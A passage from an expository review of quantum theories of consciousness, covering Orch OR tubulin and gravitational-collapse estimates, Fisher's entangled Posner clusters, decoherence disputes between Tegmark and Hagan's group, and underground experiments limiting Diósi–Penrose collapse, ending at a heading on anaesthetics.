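They calculate that about 20 billion tubulins would supply this energy if each nucleus were displaced by its own diameter. Their formula for the self-energy of one displaced carbon nucleus, Gm²/a, allows a rough check. Here G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of the nucleus (2 × 10⁻²⁶ kg) and a is its radius, which they take as 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ m. This gives about 10⁻⁴⁷ J per nucleus, so the superposition needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. A tubulin weighs as much as some 9,000 carbon atoms, so the total is about 40 billion tubulins, which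 is twice their figure but good agreement for an estimate this rough.

If one tubulin in a thousand took part, each neuron would contribute a million tubulins, and 20,000 neurons would be enough. Hameroff and Penrose point out that several neuroscientists have linked groups of about this many cells to a single conscious content. However, Hameroff and Penrose assumed the one-in-a-thousand fraction rather than measuring it.

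Elsewhere in the same paper they give E_G for 25 milliseconds as 10⁻²⁹ J, which can't be right, because that energy would cause collapse in about 10 microseconds. Both values are far smaller than the energy of random molecular motion at body temperature, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ J. Critics have asked how such a small energy could affect a protein. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E_G is an uncertainty in energy that sets the time of collapse, not a force on the protein, and that the possible outcomes of collapse have almost the same energy.

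Keeping billions of tubulins in superposition for 25 milliseconds would be very difficult, so in 2014 Hameroff and Penrose added a version that needs much less time. Two musical notes of nearly the same pitch produce a slow beat at the difference between their frequencies. In the same way, microtubule oscillations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz would beat 40 times a second. The superposition would then have to last only about a ten-millionth of a second, and its collapse would fix the timing of the beat. But a shorter time requires a larger gravitational self-energy (E_G), and so more tubulins. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, put the number at 10¹⁵, about one in ten thousand of all the tubulins in the brain.

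| Average time to collapse | E_G | Tubulins needed, as estimated for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ J | 10⁹ |
| 25 milliseconds | 4 × 10⁻³³ J | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.0001 milliseconds | 10⁻²⁷ J | 10¹⁵ |

### Why would a collapse feel like anything?

In Orch OR, collapses happen constantly throughout the universe, and each brings a tiny element of experience, which Hameroff and Penrose call proto-conscious. Most occur when a superposition becomes entangled with its random surroundings, and these have no meaning or content. A collapse becomes a conscious moment only if it is orchestrated, meaning that the superposition carries organised information and stays isolated until it reaches the threshold by itself.

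The theory does not answer Chalmers's question. It treats experience as a basic feature of the geometry of space and time, comparable to mass or electric charge, so it assumes that collapse is felt instead of explaining why. Ma and Wang object that it provides no rule for deriving a particular experience from a particular collapse. For example, its formula does not determine which collapse would be the experience of red.

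Neither the Gödel argument nor the collapse formula fills the gap. At best, the Gödel argument would show that *understanding* involves something no computer can do, but seeing red requires no mathematical insight. In the formula's present form, the timing of a collapse is random, and the non-computable choice of outcome depends on physics that nobody has written down.

### Entangled nuclei in calcium phosphate

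Fisher (2015), a physicist, argues in *Quantum Cognition* that only the spin of an atomic nucleus is isolated enough to hold a quantum state for seconds or longer in a living cell. Nuclei with a spin of one half have just two spin states and don't respond to the electric fields around them. Among the common elements of the body, only hydrogen and phosphorus have such nuclei. Fisher chose phosphorus, which cells carry in phosphate.

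The proposed mechanism begins with pyrophosphate, two joined phosphates that cells produce when they break down their fuel, ATP. An enzyme splits pyrophosphate in two, but only after the molecule has turned into the right position, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Because the two phosphorus nuclei are identical, quantum theory links their spins to the way the molecule rotates. In one joint spin state, the singlet, the amplitudes for the two directions add up. In the other three, the triplets, they cancel, so the molecule can't turn into position. In Fisher's simple model, the enzyme therefore splits only molecules in the singlet state, an entangled state in which the two spins always point in opposite directions.

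Six of the separated phosphates then combine with nine calcium ions to form a Posner molecule, a cluster about a nanometre across. Calcium and oxygen nuclei almost always have no spin, so they don't disturb the phosphorus spins. If the two halves of an entangled pair end up in different clusters, the clusters are entangled too. Fisher suggests that neurons take in the clusters when they recycle the small sacs that release neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries signals across a synapse.

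Inside the neuron, two clusters can bind only if their spin states match in a certain way. The bound pair then dissolves and releases 18 calcium ions, which make the neuron more likely to release neurotransmitter. Binding therefore works as a measurement of the spins, and entanglement would make binding in one neuron depend on binding in another.

A simplified case shows how this could coordinate two neurons. Fisher assigns each cluster a value of −1, 0 or 1, which describes how its spin state responds to a one-third turn of the cluster, and two clusters bind only if their values add up to 0. Suppose that clusters a and a′ always have opposite values, as do b and b′, and that each value is equally likely. The first neuron contains a and b, and the second contains a′ and b′. The values of a and b add up to 0 in three of their nine combinations, so the first neuron's clusters bind a third of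 the time. Whenever they do, the values of a′ and b′ also add up to 0, so the second neuron's clusters bind too. If the two neurons' clusters were not connected, both pairs would bind only one time in nine.

But as with the glued coins, correlated binding alone wouldn't prove entanglement. Fisher's formula for the chance of binding uses only the squared sizes of the amplitudes, and a classical mixture can have the same values. *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026) lists requirements for a decisive experiment, including correlations that no classical mixture could produce.

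### Which clusters could carry the entanglement?

Fisher's group estimated that the spins in a Posner molecule could stay coherent for as long as 21 days. But *Posner qubits* (Player and Hore, 2018) later calculated that the molecule's six phosphorus nuclei disturb one another much more than the surrounding water disturbs them. This put an upper limit of 37 minutes on entanglement between two molecules, and Player and Hore expected the true figure to be much lower.

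Agarwal, Kattnig and colleagues (2022), in *The Biological Qubit*, simulated 102 possible structures of the cluster. In 95 per cent of them, the entanglement fell below the detectable threshold in less than a second. It sometimes returned briefly, once as late as 119 seconds, but not reliably enough for a neuron to use. In a smaller cluster with four phosphates, called a dimer, entanglement survived for hundreds of seconds, mainly because each entangled nucleus has three neighbours disturbing it instead of five.

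The dimer solves only part of the problem. In Fisher's mechanism, binding depends on the spins because the Posner molecule looks the same after a one-third turn. Agarwal and colleagues found in earlier simulations that the molecule usually lacks this symmetry, and researchers would still have to show that dimers can bind selectively in a comparable way. Nobody had yet looked for dimers in living tissue. The enzyme step is also in doubt, since *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* cites models in which it entangles the nuclei inefficiently.

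The best evidence for Fisher's idea is indirect. In 1986 researchers reported that lithium-6 made rats more alert and lithium-7 made them less alert, and that this affected how they mothered their young. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically but have different nuclear spins. Fisher suggested that lithium can replace the calcium at the centre of a Posner molecule and disturb the phosphorus spins. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (Adams and Petruccione, 2025) cites a recent experiment in which the isotopes had different effects on how calcium phosphate forms. That result fits the proposal but doesn't show that anything was entangled.

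In Fisher's proposal, neurons still process signals through all their ordinary connections, and nuclear spins only change the probability that a synapse releases its neurotransmitter. Fisher defines "quantum cognition" as nuclear spins affecting how neurons signal, and the proposal makes no claim about experience. Even if it were fully confirmed, it would show that the brain processes some information quantum-mechanically, but it would not explain why that processing is felt.

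### Experience when a superposition forms

In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) propose that a conscious moment occurs whenever a superposition forms. Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, and the group also includes Koch. They adopt the "many worlds" reading of quantum theory, in which collapse never happens and every outcome occurs in some branch of reality. On their account, consciousness is how we experience one definite reality emerging from the many.

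They changed Penrose's timing because of an argument about entanglement. Suppose three entangled qubits are far apart, and measuring one collapses their shared superposition. If experience comes with collapse, which qubit has it?

One answer is that only the qubit measured first has the experience. But according to relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of several distant measurements came first, and therefore about which qubit had the experience. The other answer is that all three do. A sender could then send a message faster than light by choosing which qubits to measure, because a distant receiver who held their entangled partners would have an experience each time the sender measured one. Standard quantum theory rules this out. With the entangled pairs described earlier, the receiver reads 0 half the time whether or not the sender has measured anything.

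The argument assumes that the receiver can notice the experience and act on it. An experience that never changed anything the receiver could write down would carry no message. Hameroff and Penrose can't easily accept that experiences have no such effects, because they want conscious moments to influence behaviour and hold that collapse is in effect simultaneous across the whole entangled state. They could still say that each collapse produces one experience, which belongs to the entire system and to neither person separately, but they would then have to explain how it affects behaviour without giving the receiver any usable information.

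Neven and colleagues avoid the difficulty because a superposition spreads only through interactions, which can't travel faster than light. But whether a state is a superposition depends on how one describes it. The plus state, for example, is a superposition of 0 and 1 but a single definite state when described in terms of plus and minus. They suggest that the description that counts is either the one determined by interactions between the system's parts or the one with the most integrated information.

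Superpositions also form constantly in all matter, so the proposal implies a great many minds, most of them very simple. A brain would differ from other matter in its amount of entanglement, which limits how rich an experience can be and binds its parts together. Lamme attributes that binding to loops between neurons. Neven and colleagues give neural connections no particular role in binding and don't commit to any particular qubits in the brain. As in Orch OR, the link between the physical event and the feeling is a postulate.

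### Earlier proposals in which the mind acts

In two older proposals, the mind influences quantum events instead of arising from them. The physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles noted that a spike often reaches the end of a neuron without releasing any neurotransmitter. They proposed in 1992 that quantum tunnelling triggers each release, and that a mental intention can raise the probability of release. Ordinary synapses would then amplify the effect. Henry Stapp, a physicist at Berkeley, argued that a conscious choice decides which question is put to the brain's quantum state, and that repeating the question rapidly can hold a plan of action in place. Both proposals assume the mind's influence and do not try to derive experience from physics.

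### Can a quantum system make decisions?

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) raise a more general objection in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. They argue that an agent needs to build a model of the world, use it to compare possible actions, and reliably carry out the best one. Someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus might expect an 80 per cent chance of rain. If walking scores −5 in the rain and +5 when it's dry, its expected value is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. To compare this with the bus, the person has to run the same model of the morning twice, once for each action, which requires copying the model.

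Quantum theory doesn't allow anyone to copy an unknown state. Suppose a device copies a qubit onto a blank one, turning 0 into "both 0" and 1 into "both 1". Quantum operations act on each part of a superposition separately, so if the device receives a plus state, it produces an entangled pair with amplitude 1/√2 each for "both 0" and "both 1". Two copies of the plus state would have amplitude 1/2 for each of the four combinations. So a device that copies definite states correctly fails to copy superpositions.

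The agent would need copying both to take in information from its surroundings and to deliberate. Adlam and colleagues consider several ways around this requirement. The agent could swap a state out of the environment, but then the environment would no longer contain what the agent had modelled. Imperfect copies are too unreliable. Even with unlimited perfect copies supplied from outside, no purely quantum process could compare the simulated outcomes and reliably perform the best action. They conclude that agency needs classical resources, meaning states definite enough to copy.

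Supporters of the quantum theories can reply that none of them describes a purely quantum agent. In Orch OR, quantum phases alternate with classical ones, and each collapse leaves tubulins in definite states that the rest of the neuron can copy. In Fisher's proposal, nuclei adjust the output of ordinary neurons. Neven's group relies on decoherence, which produces stable states even if no collapse ever occurs.

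The hybrid reply meets the objection it addresses, but Adlam and colleagues also ask why the quantum part isn't then redundant. If ordinary neurons build the model, compare the actions and choose one, the superposition has to contribute something they can't. Penrose answers that it contributes a non-computable choice when it collapses, which depends on the disputed Gödel argument. Neven and colleagues can answer that it contributes the experience itself, since someone in severe pain is conscious without deliberating.

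## Can quantum states last long enough in the brain, and collapse as the theory needs?

Orch OR requires microtubules to stay in superposition for 25 milliseconds, or for about a ten-millionth of a second in the version that relies on beats. It also requires gravity to end the superposition at roughly the time that Penrose's formula gives. Physicists have disputed the first requirement for more than 25 years, mostly with calculations. Experiments can now test the second, because the simplest kind of gravitational collapse would make ordinary matter give off faint radiation.

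### How fast does the brain destroy a superposition?

The best-known estimate comes from Tegmark's *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999, published in a physics journal in 2000). It depends on the difference between decoherence and friction. Suppose a grain of dust in water is in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. A water molecule that bounces off the grain is too light to slow it much, but the molecule's path afterwards depends on where the grain was. A single collision therefore records the grain's position in the surroundings, and the superposition is lost for practical purposes. This means a large object can lose its superposition long before friction affects its motion. Tegmark suspects that people who expected long-lived quantum states in the brain had sometimes confused decoherence with friction.

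When a spike passes along an axon 10 centimetres long, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would therefore have these ions in a superposition of being inside and outside the axon, two positions about 10 nanometres apart.

The rate of decoherence then depends on how often something hits each ion, how much each collision reveals, and how many ions there are. A colliding particle can distinguish two positions if they are further apart than its quantum wavelength. At body temperature that wavelength is about 0.03 nanometres for an ion or a water molecule, so every collision reveals which side of the membrane the ion is on. If each ion suffers Λ collisions a second and there are N ions, the superposition lasts about

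τ ≈ 1/(NΛ).

A single ion collides with another about once every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Among a million ions, the first such collision happens within about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and so does the first collision with a water molecule.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a point where the electrical polarisation of the tubulins reverses. In a model from the earlier literature, kinks travel along the microtubule and carry about 940 times the charge of an electron. Tegmark imagined a kink in two places at once. Some physicists had argued that the water around a microtubule is ordered and belongs to the quantum system, so the calculation leaves out collisions with water. It counts only the electrical force on the nearest ion, about 26 nanometres from the centre. The force differs slightly between the two positions of the kink, so the ion's motion gradually records which one is real. The time this takes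 is roughly

τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (KNq²s),

where a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass, kT is the typical energy of thermal motion, K is the constant in the law of electrical force, N is the number of charges in the kink, q is the charge of one electron, and s is the separation between the two positions. With s about equal to the width of the microtubule, 24 nanometres, the result is around 10⁻¹³ seconds.

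| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Loss of a neuron's superposition | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Loss of a kink's superposition | 10⁻¹³ |
| A kink crossing a short microtubule | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A spike | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| Thought, speech and movement | 10⁻² to 1 |

These figures are rough, but the gap is so wide that greater precision would hardly matter. Even a neuron that needed only one ion to fire would lose its superposition in 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a sceptical assessment by physicists, describes both estimates as conservative.

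Another of Tegmark's arguments doesn't depend on the details of any quantum process. If different patterns of firing correspond to different experiences, a quantum system that shapes experience must interact with neurons. Because neurons decohere constantly, this interaction would make the quantum system decohere too. This is a strong objection to any theory that requires a superposition to last while neurons respond to it. It is a weaker objection to Orch OR and Fisher's proposal, in which the quantum process happens in isolation and ends when its result affects the neuron.

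Stapp's theory gives conscious choice a role in quantum events. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, a reply to Tegmark's paper of the same title, Stapp (2000) argues that decoherence plays an essential and constructive part in a quantum theory of the brain. So only some quantum theories of the brain, above all Orch OR, need a long-lived superposition.

### Which assumptions make the difference?

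Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in defence of Orch OR in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* They accept that a neuron can't be in a superposition of firing and not firing, and say that no current theory needs one to be. They object that Tegmark's calculation for microtubules concerns the wrong object, a travelling kink, whereas Orch OR puts individual tubulins in a superposition of two states.

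They therefore kept Tegmark's method but changed its inputs. They replaced his 24-nanometre separation between the two states with the one in Orch OR, which is about the width of an atomic nucleus, or a few millionths of a nanometre. They also replaced the kink's charge with the dipole moment of a tubulin, a measure of how unevenly its charge is spread. Ions in the cell gather around exposed charges and cancel most of their effect within about a nanometre, so the dipole is the main influence on a distant ion. Finally, they assumed that the cell's watery interior weakens electrical forces by a factor of 10.

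| Change | Lengthens the time by about |
|---|---|
| Separation of a few millionths of a nanometre | 10,000,000 |
| Weaker electrical forces in the cell | 10 |
| Dipole instead of charge, with the ion at 14 nanometres | 10 or more |

Their result is 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, eight or nine powers of ten longer than Tegmark's. Nearly all of the increase comes from the separation they chose. In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber put a separation like Tegmark's into the new dipole formula and got only 10⁻¹⁰ seconds.

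The small separation is right for Penrose's collapse, which depends on where the nuclei are, but the ions outside respond to electric charge. In the 2014 version of Orch OR, the two states can be opposite shifts of electron clouds, and an electron that moves by a nanometre moves its charge by a nanometre, even if the nuclei barely move. With that separation, Hagan and colleagues' other values imply that the quantum state lasts about a billionth of a second. Hameroff and Penrose's preferred alternative, electron spin, avoids this problem because a spin can reverse without moving any charge, but Penrose's collapse would still need the nuclei to move.

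Hagan and colleagues use the dipole of a single tubulin, but the theory calls for about 20 billion tubulins in a joint superposition lasting 25 milliseconds. If each tubulin has its own nearby ions, each adds to the loss of coherence. For this kind of electrical disturbance, the coherence time is divided by the square root of the number of tubulins, about 140,000 here, so 10⁻⁴ seconds becomes less than a billionth of a second. Supporters therefore need something that protects the whole group.

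Hagan and colleagues suggest that during the quantum phase, a gel of the protein actin would surround the microtubules, and the surfaces of both would order the water between them. This could give a bundle of microtubules a protected zone hundreds of nanometres across. Hagan's team calculates that moving the nearest disturbing ion about ten times further away would let the quantum state last between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds, which is what Orch OR needs. After the quantum phase, the gel would turn liquid and let the microtubules exchange signals with the rest of the neuron.

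The gel and the ordered water both exist, but the neutron experiments that Hagan and colleagues cite found several layers of ordered water on such surfaces and several more that were partly ordered. A layer of water molecules is about a third of a nanometre thick, so this is evidence for an ordered zone of a few nanometres. Ordered water can also contain ions, and the calculation requires them to be far away. The step from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² seconds or more therefore depends on a region being free of ions, which nobody had shown.

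Hagan and colleagues add that quantum computers can use codes to correct errors, and that a microtubule might run such a code around its circumference while it computes along its length. They propose this layout but do not say which operations would detect an error or how tubulins would carry them out.

The most interesting objection from Hagan and colleagues is that Tegmark's formula gets the effect of temperature backwards. In the formula, the time a superposition lasts grows with the square root of the temperature, so superpositions should vanish fastest near absolute zero. Because physicists find the opposite, Hagan and colleagues conclude that the theory behind the formula is flawed. Rosa and Faber answer that the formula is an approximation for warm surroundings, where the spread in the ion's position is much smaller than the ion's distance from the microtubule. When the spread is larger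 than that distance, the calculation gives a time that grows as the temperature falls.

Their answer is convincing for the brain. At body temperature an ion's minimum spread is about 0.008 nanometres, far smaller than the distance of 26 nanometres. The two would be equal only at about 30 millionths of a degree above absolute zero. Rosa and Faber only partly agree with Tegmark, though. They reject gravitational collapse, but they think the brain could still be a quantum system, with decoherence itself producing conscious moments.

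### Counting interactions instead of seconds

A decoherence time combines how often the surroundings interact with a quantum system and how much damage each interaction does. Kopel (2026), in *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop*, proposes to separate them by counting rounds, each of which is one interaction with a fresh piece of the surroundings. The count stops when the qubit can no longer carry entanglement with anything outside itself. This number is definite for the systems Kopel analyses. A decoherence time can be less definite because random phase errors alone shrink entanglement without ever bringing it exactly to zero, so the time when it "disappears" may depend only on the precision of the calculation.

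Anyone who wants such a number for a proposed quantum process in the brain has to supply four things:

1. the interaction in each round;
2. the part of the surroundings that takes part, which Kopel calls the bath;
3. the strength of the interaction;
4. the number of rounds a second.

If a qubit exchanges energy with nuclear spins in the surrounding water, and each encounter does a thousandth of the maximum damage, the qubit survives 1,762 rounds of these encounters. That is less than two billionths of a second at a trillion rounds a second, and nearly two seconds at a thousand. If each encounter did a tenth as much damage, the qubit would survive ten times as many rounds.

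Temperature matters less than the usual "warm and wet" objection suggests. Its effect depends on whether body heat is enough to excite the bath. Nuclear spins need so little energy that body heat leaves them pointing almost completely at random. Molecular vibrations need so much that nearly all of them stay in their lowest state, so a warm brain is effectively cold for a qubit that interacts only with them. Of the baths Kopel lists, only the collective motions of water molecules lie in between. In the simple exchange model, replacing the random bath with one of the coldest lengthens survival by a factor of about 4.5. In more complicated interactions, a colder bath can even destroy entanglement sooner.

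This means that only weak interactions protect Fisher's nuclear spins, since the surrounding spins are already as disordered as they can be. Kopel finds that Fisher describes well enough how the entanglement is stored, but that he gives neither a precise interaction nor a rate for the steps that process it. Kopel takes no position on whether the brain uses quantum effects.

The same approach clarifies the dispute over microtubules. Tegmark's sodium ions lose their superposition after one collision, because their possible positions are 10 nanometres apart and a single collision reveals which one is occupied. Hagan and colleagues assume a tiny separation, so each encounter reveals very little. Their case would be stronger if Orch OR specified how its qubit interacts with its surroundings, but critics say the theory doesn't even specify what the qubit is.

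### Could tubulin switch back and forth?

*The Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness is Not Biologically Feasible* (Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues, 2009) examined the tubulin switch itself. Orch OR at that time still used two shapes of tubulin as the states of its qubit. This requires the protein to pass smoothly from one shape to the other and back, as a vibrating spring does. The paper compared this requirement with experiments on how microtubules assemble and move, and concluded that tubulin doesn't meet it because the change of shape is an irreversible chemical reaction.

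A quantum operation such as the Hadamard has to be reversible, but a reaction that runs only one way gives off energy to its surroundings and leaves a record there, which destroys the superposition.

The second half of the critique concerned how tubulins might stay synchronized. In 1968 the physicist Herbert Fröhlich proposed that if a living cell supplies energy quickly enough to a set of coupled, vibrating molecules, the energy will gather in their slowest vibration. The molecules might then move together in a single quantum state, somewhat like the light in a laser. Supporters of Orch OR adopted this idea, and Hagan and colleagues drew a similar comparison with lasers in arguing that a supply of energy could outpace decoherence. Rosa and Faber also relied on Fröhlich's process.

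Reimers and colleagues worked through Fröhlich's equations and distinguished weak, strong and coherent forms of condensation. In the weak and strong forms, energy gathers in the slowest vibration to a lesser or greater degree, but the molecules needn't move in step. Only the coherent form could support quantum computing. *Study Rules Out Fröhlich Condensates in Quantum Consciousness Model* (2009) reports that no amount of mechanical energy could produce the coherent form, and that the likeliest sources would be terahertz radiation or a microwave reactor, neither of which is found in neurons. Even the non-quantum effects of strong condensation would appear at room temperature only if parts of the system were hotter than 500 kelvin, or about 230 °C.

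Supporters of Orch OR answered in *Clarifying the Tubulin bit/qubit*. They say the critics disproved their own misrepresentation of how tubulin switches. The reply defends the theory on the role of London forces (weak forces between electron clouds), the breakdown of GTP (a fuel molecule that tubulin carries) and Fröhlich's coherent vibrations.

By 2014, however, Hameroff and Penrose had stopped using the change of shape as the basis of the qubit and listed other candidates. Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2013) responded to the revision before its final publication, in *The Revised Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness*, and found it worse than the original. London forces don't provide the two definite states a qubit needs, because they come from momentary fluctuations of electron clouds. For magnetic dipoles, the revision doesn't explain how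 the qubit would be shielded from the motion of nuclei, and for nuclear spins it doesn't name the nuclei. They also point out that quantum processes that involve moving electrons usually decohere within 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds, at least 800 million times too soon for a 25-millisecond cycle.

The critics have a strong case against the original switch, since its proposers gave it up. Their evidence doesn't fully support their broader 2009 conclusion that no biologically feasible revision could work, because that conclusion assumes there are no sources of coherence beyond those they considered. But the theory's supporters can't rebut a calculation of how long the qubit would last without specifying the qubit, so the burden of proof remains with them.

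### Why collapse should make matter glow

Even if microtubules were perfectly protected, Orch OR would fail if gravity doesn't collapse superpositions. Its formula for the lifetime of a superposition, ħ/E_G, belongs to the Diósi–Penrose model. By that formula, a proton in two places would collapse after about a million years and a dust grain of 10⁻¹² kilograms after about 10⁻⁸ seconds, according to *Searching for signal of quantum collapse through X-ray emission patterns* (Piscicchia, 2025).

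These figures depend on how large a particle is assumed to be. A true point would have infinite gravitational energy, so a superposition of points would collapse instantly. Physicists avoid this by spreading each particle's mass over a length called R₀. A larger R₀ lowers the gravitational energy and slows collapse. Diósi treats R₀ as a number for experiments to find. Penrose sets it to the size of the region over which the particle's quantum state is spread, so it can't be adjusted to fit the data.

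The most direct test would put a fairly heavy object in two places at once and time its collapse, but nobody can yet keep such an object isolated for long enough. In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues looked instead for a side effect. They assume that collapses happen at random, so each one gives a particle a tiny push in a random direction. The pushes cancel on average, but the particle still jitters more and more, as a pollen grain does in water. If the particle is charged, the jitter makes it give off radiation. This happens in any piece of matter, so the experimenters don't have to create a superposition.

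The same jitter would also heat matter. If R₀ were 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of a nucleus, a gas would warm by about 10⁻⁴ degrees a second, or nearly nine degrees a day, which does not happen. This doesn't quite rule out that value of R₀, because the particles might also lose energy through the collapse process and settle at a steady temperature. Even then they would keep jittering and radiating, so radiation is the better test.

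### Listening to germanium under a mountain

The germanium experiment took place in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, under 1,400 metres of rock that blocks nearly all cosmic rays. The detector was a germanium crystal 8 centimetres wide and long. Copper and lead shielded it from radioactivity, and a flow of nitrogen kept out radon. Donadi and colleagues recorded radiation for about 62 days in 2014 and 2015, and analysed photons with energies between 1,000 and 3,800 kiloelectronvolts.

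They chose high energies because photons at those energies have wavelengths larger than a nucleus but smaller than an atom. The 32 protons in a germanium nucleus therefore radiate together and emit 32² = 1,024 times as much as a single proton, instead of 32 times. The electrons are too far from the nucleus to cancel this radiation.

The expected number of photons that the detector would record from collapse is

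1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ m³ / R₀³.

In a germanium crystal cooled with liquid nitrogen, each nucleus is spread over about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, which is R₀ on Penrose's reading. With that value, the detector should have recorded about 144,000 photons from collapse. It recorded 576 in all, and a simulation of the known radioactivity in the apparatus accounted for 506.

The 70 extra photons are weak evidence of collapse, because the simulation can't capture every source of background. Donadi and colleagues allowed that collapse might have produced some of the detected photons, and found with 95 per cent probability that it produced no more than about 110. Putting 110 into the formula gives a lower limit for R₀ of about 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly ten times the expected value. They conclude that this rules out Penrose's proposal in its present form.

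XENONnT, a dark matter detector also at Gran Sasso, has since tightened the limit. It detects flashes of light in several tonnes of liquid xenon. In *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (2025), Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues searched data from July to November 2021 for X-rays between 1 and 140 kiloelectronvolts. At these lower energies the wavelength is close to the size of an atom, so radiation from the electrons partly cancels radiation from the protons. Their analysis is the first to take this into account. They found no significant excess. The journal version, *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with the XENONnT Dark Matter Detector*, appeared in March 2026. The new limit is R₀ > 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres at 90 per cent confidence, about five times the previous best, from the Majorana Demonstrator, a germanium experiment.

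Diósi's and Penrose's versions of the formula differ by a factor of 8π, or about 25, and Aprile and colleagues used Diósi's. Because the radiation is inversely proportional to the cube of R₀, this choice changes the limit only about threefold, much less than the roughly hundredfold gap between the limit and Penrose's expected value.

### What the limits mean for tubulin

A larger R₀ means each tubulin contributes less gravitational energy, so more of them must take part. Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) describes how Catalina Curceanu, Diósi and others used the first Gran Sasso limit to calculate the number needed. If each nucleus shifts by about its own width, collapse in 25 milliseconds would need about 10²³ tubulins, but the whole brain has about 10²⁰.

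A rough check supports this. Hameroff and Penrose assumed that the mass of a carbon nucleus lies within a radius of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres when they estimated 20 billion tubulins. The Gran Sasso limit on R₀ is about 21,600 times that length. For shifts much smaller than R₀, the energy falls with the cube of this ratio, about 10¹³, so the number of tubulins needed rises from 2 × 10¹⁰ to about 2 × 10²³. The XENONnT limit would raise it by a further factor of at least several hundred.

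Curceanu's group also considered a much larger shift of about 3 nanometres, close to the size of a tubulin. About 10¹² tubulins would then be enough, roughly the number in a thousand neurons. The newer limit on R₀ should hardly change this figure, because the whole protein moves much further than R₀. But the group notes that such a superposition would far exceed any that physicists have produced.

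This version also loses the best reply to Tegmark. Hagan and colleagues reached a decoherence time of 10⁻⁴ seconds by assuming that the two states were only a few millionths of a nanometre apart. If they are 3 nanometres apart, the same formula gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds for a single tubulin. Orch OR needs a separation large enough for gravity to collapse the superposition in time but small enough to protect it from the surroundings until then, and none of the published estimates provides one.

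### Which kinds of collapse escape?

Diósi's version is still possible if R₀ is larger than the lower limit. But R₀ can't be arbitrarily large, because collapse must be strong enough to explain why nobody sees ordinary objects in two places. Aprile and colleagues put the upper limit at about 1,000 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, assuming that an object 10 micrometres across has to collapse within the hundredth of a second that the eye can resolve. The allowed range is therefore about 5 to 1,000 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Donadi and colleagues observe that R₀ then becomes an unexplained number with no apparent connection to gravity or to the particle's mass.

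Collapse could also have gone undetected if the pushes vary more smoothly over time than the experiments assume. Both experiments treat each push as independent of the last, so the jitter contains every frequency, including the very high ones that produce X-rays and gamma rays. Smoother pushes would lack those high frequencies, and the detectors would record nothing. Related models let particles lose energy as well as gain it. Aprile and colleagues say that much of the range for such models remains untested. Curceanu's group planned to develop a version that conserves energy and then look at tubulin again.

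Penrose specified how long a superposition should last, but not how it collapses. The predicted radiation follows from Diósi's equations, or from adding random, independent collapses to Penrose's formula. All the Gran Sasso results are compatible with the view that space and time settle into one shape without pushing the particles. That view would suit Orch OR, which needs collapses that are not merely random. But the view has no equations for predicting outcomes, and it doesn't help with decoherence.

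Only timing a collapse would test Penrose's formula. In 2003 Penrose and others proposed putting a mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms in a superposition of two positions, which should collapse after 2 to 13 milliseconds. If the mirror stayed in superposition well beyond 13 milliseconds, the formula would be wrong whether or not collapse gives off radiation. Existing experiments fall short. Physicists have held rubidium atoms in two places half a metre apart, but the atoms are far too light. They have also put the vibrations of about 10¹⁶ carbon atoms in diamond into a joint quantum state, but for only about 10⁻¹² seconds.

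## What have experiments with anaesthetics and microtubules found?

Supporters of quantum theories often look to anaesthetics for evidence, because these drugs remove experience while leaving much of the brain working. In Lamme's anaesthetised monkeys, for example, neurons in the visual cortex still responded to lines in front of the animals. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since 1846, yet nobody fully understands how the drugs cause unconsciousness without shutting down the whole brain, as Cockerill (2026) notes in *Your Brain Under Anesthesia Behaves Surprisingly Like a Worm's, Scientists Discover*.

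The Meyer–Overton rule relates an anaesthetic's strength to how well it dissolves in olive oil. The rule holds for molecules with very different chemistry, so anaesthetics may work through weak physical attraction in oily pockets of proteins or membranes. Supporters of Penrose and Hameroff's theory think the relevant pockets are in microtubules. Most researchers focus instead on the receptors and ion channels that neurons use to signal, and many think different anaesthetics act on different targets.

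Animals can't report losing consciousness, so experimenters lay them on their backs and check whether they turn over. They usually measure an anaesthetic's strength by the dose at which half the animals fail to turn over. This tests movement as well as awareness. Anaesthetics also affect paramecia (single-celled organisms) and plants, as Kelz and Mashour (2019) describe in *The Biology of General Anesthesia from Paramecium to Primate*, so an effect on a cell or a reflex need not be an effect on consciousness.

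To support a quantum theory of consciousness, researchers would need separate evidence that a quantum effect occurs in living tissue, that it changes what neurons do, and that this change produces or alters experience.

### Xenon isotopes in mice

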